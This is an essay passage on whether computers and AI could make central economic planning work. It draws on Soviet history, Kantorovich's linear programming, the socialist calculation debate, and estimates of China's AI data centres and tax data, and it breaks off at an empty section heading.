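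Published sources also gave a one-sided picture, because supporters of the network wrote books and articles while its opponents worked in closed commissions. American officials might have corrected this impression with Soviet statistics, but these were becoming scarce. CIA specialists on the electronics industry complained that the flow of useful figures from Moscow had "virtually ceased", and that the Soviets had released no production data on vacuum tubes or semiconductors since 1961 (CIA, 1966).

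American officials expected the programme to succeed because they misunderstood how the Soviet state worked. In a 1964 study of Soviet research on artificial intelligence, CIA analysts suggested that machines able to improve economic and strategic decisions would "obviously" strengthen the Soviet Union's "relatively monolithic system". But the ministries were rivals, so a Party endorsement was weaker evidence that they would act than it would have been in a monolithic state. The analysts needed to ask who would pay for the network and who would lose by it.

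### Telling a programme from an announcement

Anyone now judging an authoritarian state's AI programme from its official plans faces the same difficulty. Useful evidence includes money a named body has committed, machines it has installed, the work people do with them, and results an outsider can check. In 1966 the Soviet network had a decree to begin a smaller system and at most a few per cent of the computers it needed.

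No single kind of evidence is enough. The Soviet management systems would have passed the first two tests, since the state paid for and installed thousands of them, but they would have failed the third because the computers did so little useful work. The official savings figures would have misled anyone who accepted them as results.

A current example is Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and US export controls limit its access to advanced manufacturing. Local officials held a ceremony in October 2023, when builders began clearing land in three zones. One report suggests the campus could eventually have 50 buildings. The research group Epoch AI tried to find out how much of the campus was operating.

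For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI bought high-resolution satellite images and identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. Computers turn their electricity into heat, so cooling capacity shows roughly how much power the machines inside can use. All three zones of the site contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers and so probably hold no powerful AI chips. A count of buildings, like the CIA's count of computing centres, would have included them.

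That left four buildings with cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To see whether they were running, Cottier and Bye looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that spinning fans leave in a satellite image. Three showed signs of operation. In September 2026, a local government notice announced that the completion paperwork for the fourth was done. Epoch AI took this to mean only that the structure was finished, and allowed three more months for installing servers.

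The number of chips is harder to establish, because nobody can see them from above. Cottier and Bye inferred the models from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use, and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, so the 910Cs alone equal about 80,000 H100s. Their total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

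They estimate that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even the top of the range would put it at only about an eighth, so the uncertainty does not change the conclusion much.

The dated record in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how fast the site is growing:

| Date | Computing power in operation (H100-equivalents) |
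|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 |
| June 2025 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | 104,000 (estimate) |
| February 2028 | 141,000 (projection) |

Horinger is a working data centre, much smaller than its largest American rival, and its capacity doubled in three months. The evidence is strongest on installed machines. The cost of $6.4 billion is Epoch AI's estimate, not a published budget, so it is weak evidence of what anyone committed to spend. Moving fans show that the machines are drawing power but not what they are calculating or for whom.

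### Dismissing a programme that is real

An analyst who has learned to distrust announcements can make the opposite mistake. The abacuses in Soviet accounting offices were a poor guide to Soviet air defence. The CIA electronics specialists showed how to get at the hidden part of the industry from scattered official figures. They let *x* stand for electronics output in 1956, in billions of roubles. Official growth figures made output in 1965 equal to 5.92*x*. A Soviet official had said that electronics' share of all machine-building rose by eight percentage points over the same years, and machine-building output had risen from 19.8 to 61 billion:

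5.92*x* / 61 − *x* / 19.8 = 0.08

The industry's estimated output was about 1.7 billion roubles in 1956 and 10.2 billion in 1965. After removing components counted twice and subtracting civilian goods, the calculation attributed nearly three-quarters of the output to military, space and research work. It assumed that the industry had met its target of quadrupling output between 1958 and 1965, which nobody had confirmed, but those were areas where Soviet computing worked.

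Outside estimates of China's data-centre capacity also vary widely. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Dylan Patel and Patrick Schaabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis write that published figures differ by a factor of 15. They reject the common assumption that many of the centres stand empty. They count more than 1,000 sites with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. SemiAnalysis sells this data, and the total covers all data centres, not only those for AI. But the 345 million monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao are also evidence that the centres are in use.

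Some announcements may well turn into working sites. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), people familiar with the project say that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so the cluster would add nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Horinger has now.

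Electricity is another reason to take the programme seriously. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026), the journalists Yew Lun Tian and Philip Wen report that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. Chips still limit China more than electricity does. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Venkat Somala and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times Huawei's. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030, but think the company is unlikely to catch up while export controls hold.

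## Could a faster computer have produced a good plan?

Analysts of Chinese AI count chips, much as the CIA's economists judged the Soviet network partly by the number of machines it would need. Soviet planners certainly lacked computing power, and even Gosplan's computer system of the 1980s handled only broad groups of products. A faster computer would have let them include more goods, but it is less clear that the plan would have been good. Economists began arguing in 1920, before computers existed, over whether planners could compare costs without a market, and in 1939 a Leningrad mathematician worked out how to calculate the best plan from a given set of figures.

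### Kantorovich's method

In the late 1930s the laboratory of the Plywood Trust asked Leningrad State University how to divide work among machines. Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematics professor there, found that many other problems had the same form, such as cutting materials with the least scrap, dividing up farmland and routing freight. He presented a solution in May 1939, and it later appeared in English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960).

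Each of these questions is about how to get the largest total of something, such as finished goods, within fixed limits on machines or materials. Output also has to change in proportion to inputs, so that twice the machine time gives twice the parts. Solving problems of this kind is called linear programming, and the quantity being maximized is called the objective function.

Kantorovich began with a workshop that had three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe, and made an item from two parts. If every machine made equal numbers of both parts, the workshop would finish 77 items a day. But a milling machine made the second part twice as fast as the first, while the automatic lathe made it more than two and a half times as fast. So Kantorovich gave the automatic lathe only the second part and the turret lathes only the first, and used the milling machines to even up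 the numbers. Output rose to 86 items a day without any new equipment.

A good engineer could find this plan by eye. But with dozens of machines and parts, the usual methods of calculus would have required solving thousands or even millions of systems of equations. Kantorovich instead gave each part a number, which he called a "resolving multiplier", and adjusted the numbers until the plan balanced. Van de Panne and Rahnama showed in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that his method is equivalent to a version of the simplex method, the standard technique that George Dantzig developed independently in the United States in the 1940s.

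Western firms also had to allocate machines, but Kantorovich mistakenly thought such problems arose mostly in the Soviet economy, because he believed a capitalist owner simply made whatever earned the most money. His work on optimal planning later won him a Nobel Prize, and Gardner (1990) describes the multipliers as crucial to that work.

### Two plants and a false report

The multipliers are now called shadow prices. A good's shadow price is how much the objective would rise if the planners had one more unit of it.

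Plant A can make 6 frames or 2 motors a day, and Plant B can make 4 frames or 4 motors. Either plant can divide its day between the two. One frame and one motor make a set, and the planners want as many sets as possible. If each plant made equal numbers of frames and motors, A would produce 1.5 sets and B would produce 2, for a total of 3.5.

B gives up only one frame for each motor, while A gives up three, so B should make only motors. If A spends a share *a* of its day on frames, the two plants together produce:

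frames = 6*a*
motors = 4 + 2(1 − *a*) = 6 − 2*a*

These are equal when *a* is three quarters, which gives 4.5 sets.

With one extra frame, A could spend slightly less time on frames and more on motors, and the total would rise by 0.25 sets. An extra motor would raise it by 0.75. These increases are the shadow prices of a frame and a motor. At these prices, a day at B is worth 3 if it makes motors but only 1 if it makes frames. A day at A is worth 1.5 either way, which is why A can make some of each. No plan can make more than 4.5 sets a day, because the parts of a set are worth 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and the most that the two plants can make in a day is worth 1.5 + 3 = 4.5.

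Now suppose A's director wants an easier target and reports that the plant can make only 4 frames a day. The calculation then assigns A to frames and B to motors all day, for a total of 4 sets. A finishes its 4 frames in two thirds of the day and is idle for the rest. The arithmetic is correct, but the false report lowers output by half a set a day. A faster computer working from the same report would have produced the same plan sooner.

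The false report also distorts prices. It raises the shadow price of a frame from 0.25 to somewhere between 0.33 and 0.5, so planners who trusted that price might build new capacity for frames while A's capacity stood idle.

Planners also cannot solve the problem by assuming that everyone lies. If they raised every reported figure for frames by half, they would correct A's false 4 to the true 6. But if A had honestly reported 6, they would enter 9. They would then assign A just over half a day on frames and expect 4.9 sets, but A would make only about 3.3 frames, enough for 3.3 sets. The honest plant would damage the plan more than the dishonest one, and the planners could not tell from the figures which kind they were dealing with.

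### The socialist calculation debate

Kantorovich's shadow prices bear on an older argument about whether a socialist economy could calculate costs. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not. One of his examples was building a railway. A private builder can find the cheapest method by comparing the prices of materials, machines and labour, which reflect what other people would pay to use them elsewhere. Under socialism the state owns all the machines and raw materials, so nobody trades them and they have no prices.

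Mises accepted that a socialist state could sell consumer goods in a market, and that a farmer working alone could weigh hunting against pasture without prices. But he thought the chains of production in a modern economy were too long for anyone to judge without prices, so the planners would be "groping in the dark". The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who defend socialist planning, set out his case in detail in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993).

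Shadow prices only partly answer Mises. They let planners compare costs even though nobody has sold a frame or a motor. But Mises thought prices were informative because they came from owners' decisions about what to keep and what to give up. Shadow prices are calculated from the capacities and goals that planners supply, so they are only as good as those inputs.

They were also awkward for Soviet Marxists, who held that value came from labour. Kantorovich called them "objectively determined valuations", and in a later book he argued that they agreed with the labour theory of value. The American statistician Cosma Shalizi (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012) points out that the same proof would work for any other input, such as water or electricity. He suspects that Kantorovich knew this and was providing ideological cover, much as the three defenders of cybernetics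 had done in 1955.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the best-known reply to Mises in the 1930s. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that a system of equations could describe a socialist economy in balance. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. Lange replied that planners did not need to solve them. They could announce a price for every material and machine, and tell managers to treat the prices as given and produce at the lowest cost. They would then raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up.

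In the two-plant example, suppose the planners start with prices of 0.4 for a frame and 0.6 for a motor, and each plant makes whichever gives it the most valuable output. A makes 6 frames and B makes 4 motors, so there are too many frames. The planners change the prices to 0.2 and 0.8, and both plants make motors, leaving no frames. Further corrections bring the prices close to 0.25 and 0.75 without the planners solving an equation.

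But this would have been wasteful if the factories had really been following the prices, because they would have made 4 sets on the first day and none on the second. Cottrell and Cockshott raise the same difficulty for Lange's scheme, since a shortage of one part can stop many other factories while the planners are still adjusting prices. Even the final prices would not be enough for A to work out how to divide its day, because frames and motors would then be worth the same to it.

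Many Western economists after the war thought Lange had won. Hayek disagreed, and his main objection went beyond the number of equations. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the facts planners need are scattered among millions of people, who often cannot put them into words, so no one can gather them in one place. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Hayek called such facts "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" (quoted in Cwik and Engelhardt, *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, 2023).

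Suppose the foreman at plant A knows that the frame press runs badly in damp weather, and that a certain retired fitter can usually get it going. The figure of 6 frames a day may be honest and still be wrong on a given morning, and no reporting form has a place for what the foreman knows. Hayek wanted people with this kind of knowledge to make the decisions, and thought market prices would give them enough information about the rest of the economy.

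He also argued that some of the figures don't exist until people trade. Consumers may not know how much they want a new product until they see it in a shop at a certain price. Don Lavoie, an American economist who reopened the debate in 1985, concluded that the two sides had been addressing different questions. Lange had shown how to find the right prices in an economy that doesn't change, while Mises and Hayek were asking how people discover new methods and wants in one that does.

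In his 1967 essay "The Computer and the Market", Lange returned to the argument and treated it as almost settled. His answer to Hayek and Robbins was now "so what's the trouble?" He wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age. He also argued that a computer could do its trial and error internally, without the real shortages and gluts that occur in a market.

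Lange granted the market some advantages, since some problems might be too large for any computer, and forecasts of what shoppers would buy still had to be tested in the shops. But he thought market prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes what people want. A television industry, for instance, creates the demand for television sets. His one-second answer, however, assumed that planners had the figures for the equations, which Hayek had doubted. Cottrell and Cockshott, who share Lange's politics, concede that this version of his scheme needs all the relevant information in advance.

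### How large is the calculation?

Lange offered no calculation to support his claim of less than a second. Shalizi made one for a plan of Kantorovich's kind. For *n* things to decide and *m* limits on them, the best guaranteed methods need a number of arithmetic steps proportional to:

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε)

Here ε is the error the planners will accept. If *m* and *n* grow together, the number of steps rises roughly as *n* to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

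In 1983 the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products, according to the economist Alec Nove. In 2012 good software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and the solving time rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps, because the solving time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error. Calculating only the shadow prices and letting factories respond to them is as hard as calculating the plan.

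A reader of Shalizi's essay objected that a supercomputer was about 50,000 times faster than a desktop and could finish the calculation in a week. By the same arithmetic, Frontier, an American supercomputer that performs about 1.1 quintillion operations a second, would take less than an hour. The real time would be longer, because a supercomputer gets its speed from many processors working at once, and the steps of a large linear programme are hard to divide among them. But Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is not a permanent barrier. He writes in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle".

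Cottrell and Cockshott had already made a much lower estimate. Their method starts from the inputs each product needs and calculates the total inputs required for a chosen final output. They assumed 10 million products and a mid-1980s supercomputer, which would have needed about 1.5 million years to solve the equations exactly by the textbook method.

An approximate method is far quicker. Like the clerk's chain from steel to coal and back to steel, it follows every product's requirements through repeated rounds until the amounts still missing are tiny. With 20 rounds, the calculation takes about three years. The computer can save more time because economies are sparse, meaning that most goods are not inputs to most others. If each product has about 100 direct inputs, the computer can skip the blank entries and finish in 17 minutes.

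Their method may even have been within reach of Soviet machines. The 17-minute version needs about 200 billion instructions. The BESM-6 of the late 1960s performed about 800,000 operations a second, according to P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms*, so it would have needed about three days. The list of inputs, with a billion entries, would not have fit in its memory, but the machine could in principle have read the list from tape, which would have taken longer. Yet the first Soviet table of this kind, in 1960, distinguished only 157 products.

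Shalizi thought this answered an easier question than Kantorovich's. In the two-plant example, the Cottrell and Cockshott method would show that 4.5 sets need 4.5 frames and 4.5 motors, but not that B should make the motors. It takes the planners' chosen output as given and assumes one way of making each product, whereas Kantorovich started from a factory that could make the same part on several machines. Shalizi called the idea that adding up was the hard part "preposterously optimistic".

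Shalizi was partly unfair to Cockshott's earlier paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, which did more than add up requirements. Cockshott's program began with a limited stock of materials and moved it from industries exceeding their targets to those falling short. He estimated that balancing a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps, which the fastest machines of the time could do in under a minute. When he tested the program on invented economies, it tended to settle too early and leave materials unused, so he added random changes to help it escape poor solutions. But it still assumed one industry for each product and fixed recipes, so Shalizi's main objection still applies. According to P2P Foundation, Cockshott replied that his opponents' estimates relied on "pathologically inefficient" methods.

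Estimates in a later exchange varied even more widely. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt imagined planners dividing 80,000 goods among 6 billion people with different tastes, and calculated that the 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years. In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, Cottrell (2021) replied that hardly any socialist had proposed this, since shops could distribute consumer goods. He also found a better algorithm that would take about five minutes. Cwik and Engelhardt objected that Cottrell had treated each good separately, although a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. They allowed for this and raised the number of goods to 373 million, the number of products on Amazon.

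| Estimate | What the computer calculates | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottrell and Cockshott | Inputs for a given output of 10 million products | Mid-1980s supercomputer | 17 minutes |
| Shalizi | Best plan for 12 million products in 1,000 places | Desktop, with generous assumptions | About 1,000 years |
| Engelhardt | Division of 80,000 goods among 6 billion people | The 500 fastest supercomputers of 2013 | 10.5 quintillion years |
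| Cottrell | The same division, each good treated separately | One quadrillion operations a second | About 5 minutes |
| Cwik and Engelhardt | Division of 373 million goods among 8.2 billion people and firms | One quintillion operations a second | 108,529 years |

The last figure is questionable. Cwik and Engelhardt count about 3*m*² operations for each user when there are *m* goods, and at the speed they assume, a single pass through all the users would take about 109 years. Their published figure is a thousand times larger, apparently because they scaled it up from the running time of Cottrell's desktop program. They also find that the same machine could handle about 59,000 goods in a day.

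The estimates differ so much mainly because they are for different problems. Adding up the inputs for a chosen output has been easy for decades. Choosing the best of all possible plans for every product in every town is much harder, but planners could come close by dividing the problem into parts. Shalizi points out that each part would then be something like a firm, and the planners would still have to coordinate the parts, perhaps through something like a market.

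Faster computers less easily overcome the difficulty of planning with fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly the same whether the plane is full or almost empty, which breaks the linear model's rule that output changes in proportion to inputs. No general method can find the best plan quickly when many activities have fixed costs. Kantorovich acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Cockshott (2007), *A startling quotation from Engels*, that the difficulties grow when planners go beyond the linear model. Markets do not find the best plan in these conditions either, so planners would not need a perfect answer to match them.

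### Computation, data, incentives and objectives

More computing power would have removed only the first of the planners' four obstacles, computation. It would have let Gosplan trace the full chain from tubes to steel, coal and ore, and compare many versions of a plan. Both would have improved planning, but only if ministries and enterprises used the results. Veduta, a Moscow professor who still defends central planning, writes in *Some Lessons on Planning for the Twenty-First Century* that the mathematical models at CEMI had nothing in common with Gosplan's practice of balancing the plan by hand.

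Data are a separate obstacle. At 100 inputs each, 10 million products need a billion figures, or about 23,000 from each of the country's 44,000 industrial enterprises. Someone has to measure these figures and revise them whenever a factory changes a machine or a supplier. A Soviet-era researcher quoted by Said complained of spending 90 per cent of the time cleaning data and 10 per cent modelling. A faster computer shortens the modelling, which was the smaller part of the work.

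Cottrell and Cockshott proposed to collect the figures through a network of cheap computers in every enterprise, with a spreadsheet describing how each one made its products. This would work well for facts people already record, such as the tons of coal in a yard. It would capture less of the foreman's knowledge of the press, and nothing about methods that nobody has tried. To find new methods, Cottrell and Cockshott suggested an "innovation budget", which several agencies would use to fund experiments and add the successful ones to the plan. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest for wants and techniques that people are still discovering, and weakest for the stocks and known production methods that made up most of the Soviet plan. Whether newer AI systems can gather the less formal kinds of knowledge is a separate question.

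Whether people with the facts report them truthfully depends on their incentives. Planners could allow statistically for accidental errors that fell equally on both sides and still do well on average. But Soviet reports leaned in one direction because directors wanted easier plans, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical way to deal with deliberate lies. Paying factories by shadow prices would not necessarily help. After A's false report, the price of a frame could be as high as 0.5, making A's 4 frames worth 2 a day. With an honest report, A would have earned only 1.5 for a full day's work.

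The remaining obstacle is the objective, because nobody can use linear programming without first deciding what to maximise. Kantorovich avoided the question by assuming a "given assortment", a fixed ratio in which people wanted goods, like the one frame and one motor in the example. Suppose that farmers also need spare motors for repairs. If the planners value a spare motor at 0.7 of a set, the best plan is to make 4.5 sets. If they value it at 0.8, the best plan is to make 6 motors and no sets. This small change in one number changes the best plan completely, and more computing cannot determine which number is right.

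A private firm can usually take profit as its objective, which is one reason planning works inside large companies. The state cannot use profit for the whole economy the way a firm does, because it sets many of the prices that would determine profit. Shalizi doesn't think market prices solve the moral problem either, since they give most weight to the wishes of people with the most money. He also doubts that a dictator would find the choice easier. One person cannot have a considered opinion on how many cotton sheets are worth one lab coat, for every size and colour in every town. Officials would have to fill in the numbers, and they would do it by bargaining among themselves.

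## Does AI solve the planners' information problem?

Soviet planners got most of their information from enterprise directors, who had reason to understate what they could produce because they wanted easy plans. Much of what workers knew was never written down. Advanced AI could help with both problems. Ordinary business now leaves electronic records that do not depend on directors' reports, and language models can use notes and conversations that would not have fit on a Soviet form.

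### The case for AI planning

The Kharkov factory that used up its steel tube faster than planned would have relied on a clerk to type its stock into Glushkov's network. Today the mill would issue an electronic invoice for each delivery, the bank would record the payment, a tracker would log the truck's route, and a camera in the storeroom could count the tubes. A director who wanted to exaggerate the factory's needs would have to make all these records agree, which would take the help of the mill, the bank and the haulier.

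Language models could collect some of the knowledge that Hayek thought planners never could. For example, a foreman's knowledge that a frame press runs badly in damp weather may have left traces in repair notes, messages to colleagues and recordings of the machine. A model that processed ten years of this material alongside weather records might find the pattern even if the foreman had never mentioned it. AI agents could then move the day's work to another plant and order a spare part within minutes.

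In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu concluded from this that a "super-AI" with access to all the data people's devices record about their transactions would "surely bury Hayek". Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) quotes the passage in a hostile reply. In Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, the finance professor Craig Pirrong, another critic, quotes Sandbu's further claim that AI might go beyond prices altogether by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost".

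### When headquarters should decide

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a more careful argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They ask whether a business's headquarters or its local managers should control its assets, using a chain of cafés as an example. The parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. Finally they divide the proceeds, and each share depends on what that party could have earned with or without the others. A manager who owns a café could leave with it, so ownership brings a larger share of the proceeds and a reason to work harder.

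Central ownership has a different advantage, which is that headquarters can coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is certainly better if:

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 per cent.

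To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then assume that managers cannot pass on their local knowledge. Without that knowledge, a café is worth nothing to headquarters, so the gain from coordination disappears and managers should own the cafés. If AI turns the knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the gain returns. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, they stated the underlying principle as "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making".

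A headquarters might also have all the data and be unable to deal with it. If it can process only *K* of its *N* cafés, the condition becomes:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 cafés and the same α, coordination would have to multiply the return by about 2.4 if headquarters could process 50 cafés, but only by about 1.2 if it could process all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, because models can already take in hundreds of pages at once and look up more as needed.

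The model gives a good account of why a chain of shops might centralise, but it fits a planned economy less well. Its managers choose how hard to work, but they never lie about what they know, and they earn more when the whole business does better. A Soviet director did better when Moscow underestimated the factory's capacity. The model also has a single headquarters, whereas Gosplan, TsSU and the ministries were rivals.

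Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentive to develop their skills, which would leave less new local knowledge for an AI system to collect. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) had already linked centralised information to centralised authority, and so to inequality and corruption.

### The debate in China

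Chinese writers were making the case for planning with data several years before today's chatbots. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, questioned the belief that the market economy is the best system and expected data to make planning more important. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes him. In 2018 the legal scholar Feng Xiang wrote in Noema that AI under market control would create an oligopoly of "data billionaires". Feng thought that big data and "robust feedback loops" could instead make a working planned economy possible. Soviet economic cyberneticians made a very similar argument in the 1960s.

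Wang and Li, in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition*, proposed a "plan-oriented market economy". In a passage that Boing Boing (2017) reprinted, they argued that markets neglect the "long tail" of demand, the many unusual wants that few people share, because serving them costs too much. They thought producers with enough data could plan for each person's preferences. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see the long tail as a weakness of AI, since algorithms learn well from common cases and often fail in rare ones. Both views can be right, because a planner could use the purchase records of someone who buys an odd shoe size every year but would have no such records for a shoe that nobody makes.

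In August 2026 The Economist reported that some Chinese economists, including people connected with state planning, saw AI as a cure for the weakness that left Soviet shops short of goods. Vesti, a Russian state news site, summarised the report and added a story about the Soviet plan for 1981–85. The planners had ordered mass production of cheap tinned seaweed, but hardly anyone wanted it, and pyramids of unsold tins became a symbol of the system's failure. AI would help with a mistake like this, because a modern retailer's software would detect within days that the tins were not selling.

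Vesti also quoted the economist Daron Acemoglu as saying that AI could match supply and demand in real time. He was more doubtful in his own column, which Khaleej Times published as *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (Acemoglu, 2023). He wrote that AI might have changed the argument even if Hayek had been right. But he later quoted Hayek's remark that the knowledge in question "cannot enter into statistics", and took it to mean that even an all-powerful language model might not be able to handle it.

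Other Chinese economists reject the idea. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens planning in logistics, monitoring and forecasting, but argues that a planner would still receive false reports, rely on measures that people game, and have to choose an objective. Xu (2018), in *China Should Learn From History Before Embracing AI*, warned against "blind worship" of big data and AI. According to reading notes by the blogger aritang, Yuyu Chen of Peking University expects AI to make prices more necessary because it greatly expands the range of things people could produce.

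In *China’s AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis describes another group, Marxists who expect AI-driven robots to cut the labour in every product until goods become extremely cheap. Planning mistakes would then cost less, but planners would still have to work out which goods to make.

### Invoices as a test

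China's value-added tax gives the state data that do not depend on officials' reports. Suppose a mill sells tubes for 100 yuan and charges 13 yuan of tax. The factory that buys them makes a machine, sells it for 150 yuan and charges 19.5 yuan of tax. It can subtract the mill's 13 yuan and pay the state 6.5, but only if it holds the mill's invoice. So even if the mill would like to hide the sale, the factory has a good reason to insist on recording it. Tax authorities have compared buyers' and sellers' invoices by computer since the 1990s, under a programme called the Golden Tax Project, and in December 2024 they extended fully digital invoices to the whole country.

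In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song used tax records to check China's official output figures. Local governments collect the data behind those figures, and their officials have had a strong incentive to report fast growth. When the economists re-estimated output from value-added tax, growth in the years after 2008 was almost two percentage points a year below the official rate. The exact gap is uncertain because tax receipts also depend on how strictly collectors enforce the law. Still, the study shows that a government can use transaction records to detect the kind of inflated reporting that Gosplan could only guess at.

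People also adapt to this system. Criminals set up shell companies to sell invoices for trades that never took place, which buyers use to claim deductions. Shoppers cannot deduct the tax and have little reason to ask for an invoice, so local authorities have run lotteries that use invoices as tickets.

Invoices also leave out people who are not buying or selling. Li Daokui of Tsinghua University put China's true unemployment rate at 10.2 per cent, double the official figure (Semafor, *China's economic woes are deep, prominent economist argues*, 2026). Different definitions of unemployment may explain some of the gap, but an AI planner would still have to use one of the two figures, and a faster model would not help determine which was closer to the truth.

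### Hidden capacity

Understated capacity is harder to detect than overstated needs, because sensors record only what a factory has done. When the director of plant A reported 4 frames a day instead of 6, the plant stood idle for part of each day, so a counter on the press would have revealed the lie. But the director could have run the press at two-thirds speed all day, and the counter and electricity meter readings would then have matched the false figure.

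A planner could catch this by comparing plant A with others that use the same press, and AI makes it easy to compare thousands of plants. But comparison works better for old technology than for new. The economist Frey writes in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that Soviet planners could manage standard operations but had no benchmarks for judging a factory when technology was uncertain. Nobody can tell whether the first plant to use a new process is slow or doing well.

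Comparing plants can fail to show how much they could produce, even when their technology is old. If the planners raise a plant's target whenever the plant beats it, all the directors have the same reason to run their presses slowly. The remedy is to let a plant keep some of the gain from working faster. AI cannot supply that remedy, because the planners have to keep their promise to share the gain.

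Pirrong makes a related point about companies, whose employees know a great deal that their employers do not. Companies use accounting systems and pay schemes to draw out this knowledge, and he asks why that would be easy for AI when it is so hard for firms. AI does make some of it easier, because a model can read every repair note and message, which no manager has time to do. But if workers learned that their messages were being used to set their targets, they would probably change what they wrote.

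In Frey's example from China, officials chased patent counts as a measure of innovation, and the registries filled with low-value filings. Like an invoice, a patent registry does not rely on an official's report, but it became a worse guide to innovation once officials' careers depended on it. AI has therefore weakened the incentive problem where planners can check a claim against an independent record or a similar plant, but people who know which records the planners use can change what goes into them.

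### Companies that already plan

Supporters of planning often point out that large companies run their operations from the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose headquarters used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, its co-founder, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

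Walmart linked all its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and in 1991 it began generating orders for each shop automatically. Central managers decided what each shop would stock and how much of it. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail fell from about half to about a third. Big chains also benefited from buying in bulk, so data can explain only part of their growth, and nearly all of that growth came before modern AI.

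These companies prove that a central office with good sales data can plan for thousands of sites, but not that it could do so without a market around it. Walmart's data come from customers who spend their own money and can shop elsewhere. The company pays its suppliers prices that reflect what other buyers would pay, so it can work out whether a plan made a real profit, which Gosplan could not do.

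In his reply to Sandbu, published by the Property and Freedom Society, the economist Saifedean Ammous follows Mises in arguing that the problem is property, and that the whole argument about knowledge is a mistake. He says Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people, while socialism failed in tiny Estonia, because Amazon has owners who gain from correct plans and lose from wrong ones. More data would not remove that difference. But the managers who do a large company's planning mostly do not own it, so outside prices and the risk of bankruptcy may matter more than ownership itself.

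Electricity markets show how central calculation can work alongside private owners. Pirrong describes how American grid operators collect offers to sell power and bids to buy it for each location, in some cases every five minutes. An optimisation program then decides which power stations will run. He notes that this resembles the scheme of Lange and the economist Abba Lerner. The prices the program calculates are shadow prices of the kind Kantorovich discovered. But the figures come from owners who can lose money by making a bad offer, and everyone is trading the same product, which meters can measure exactly. This method would be harder to use for tubes, which come in thousands of types.

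### Knowledge that comes from trading

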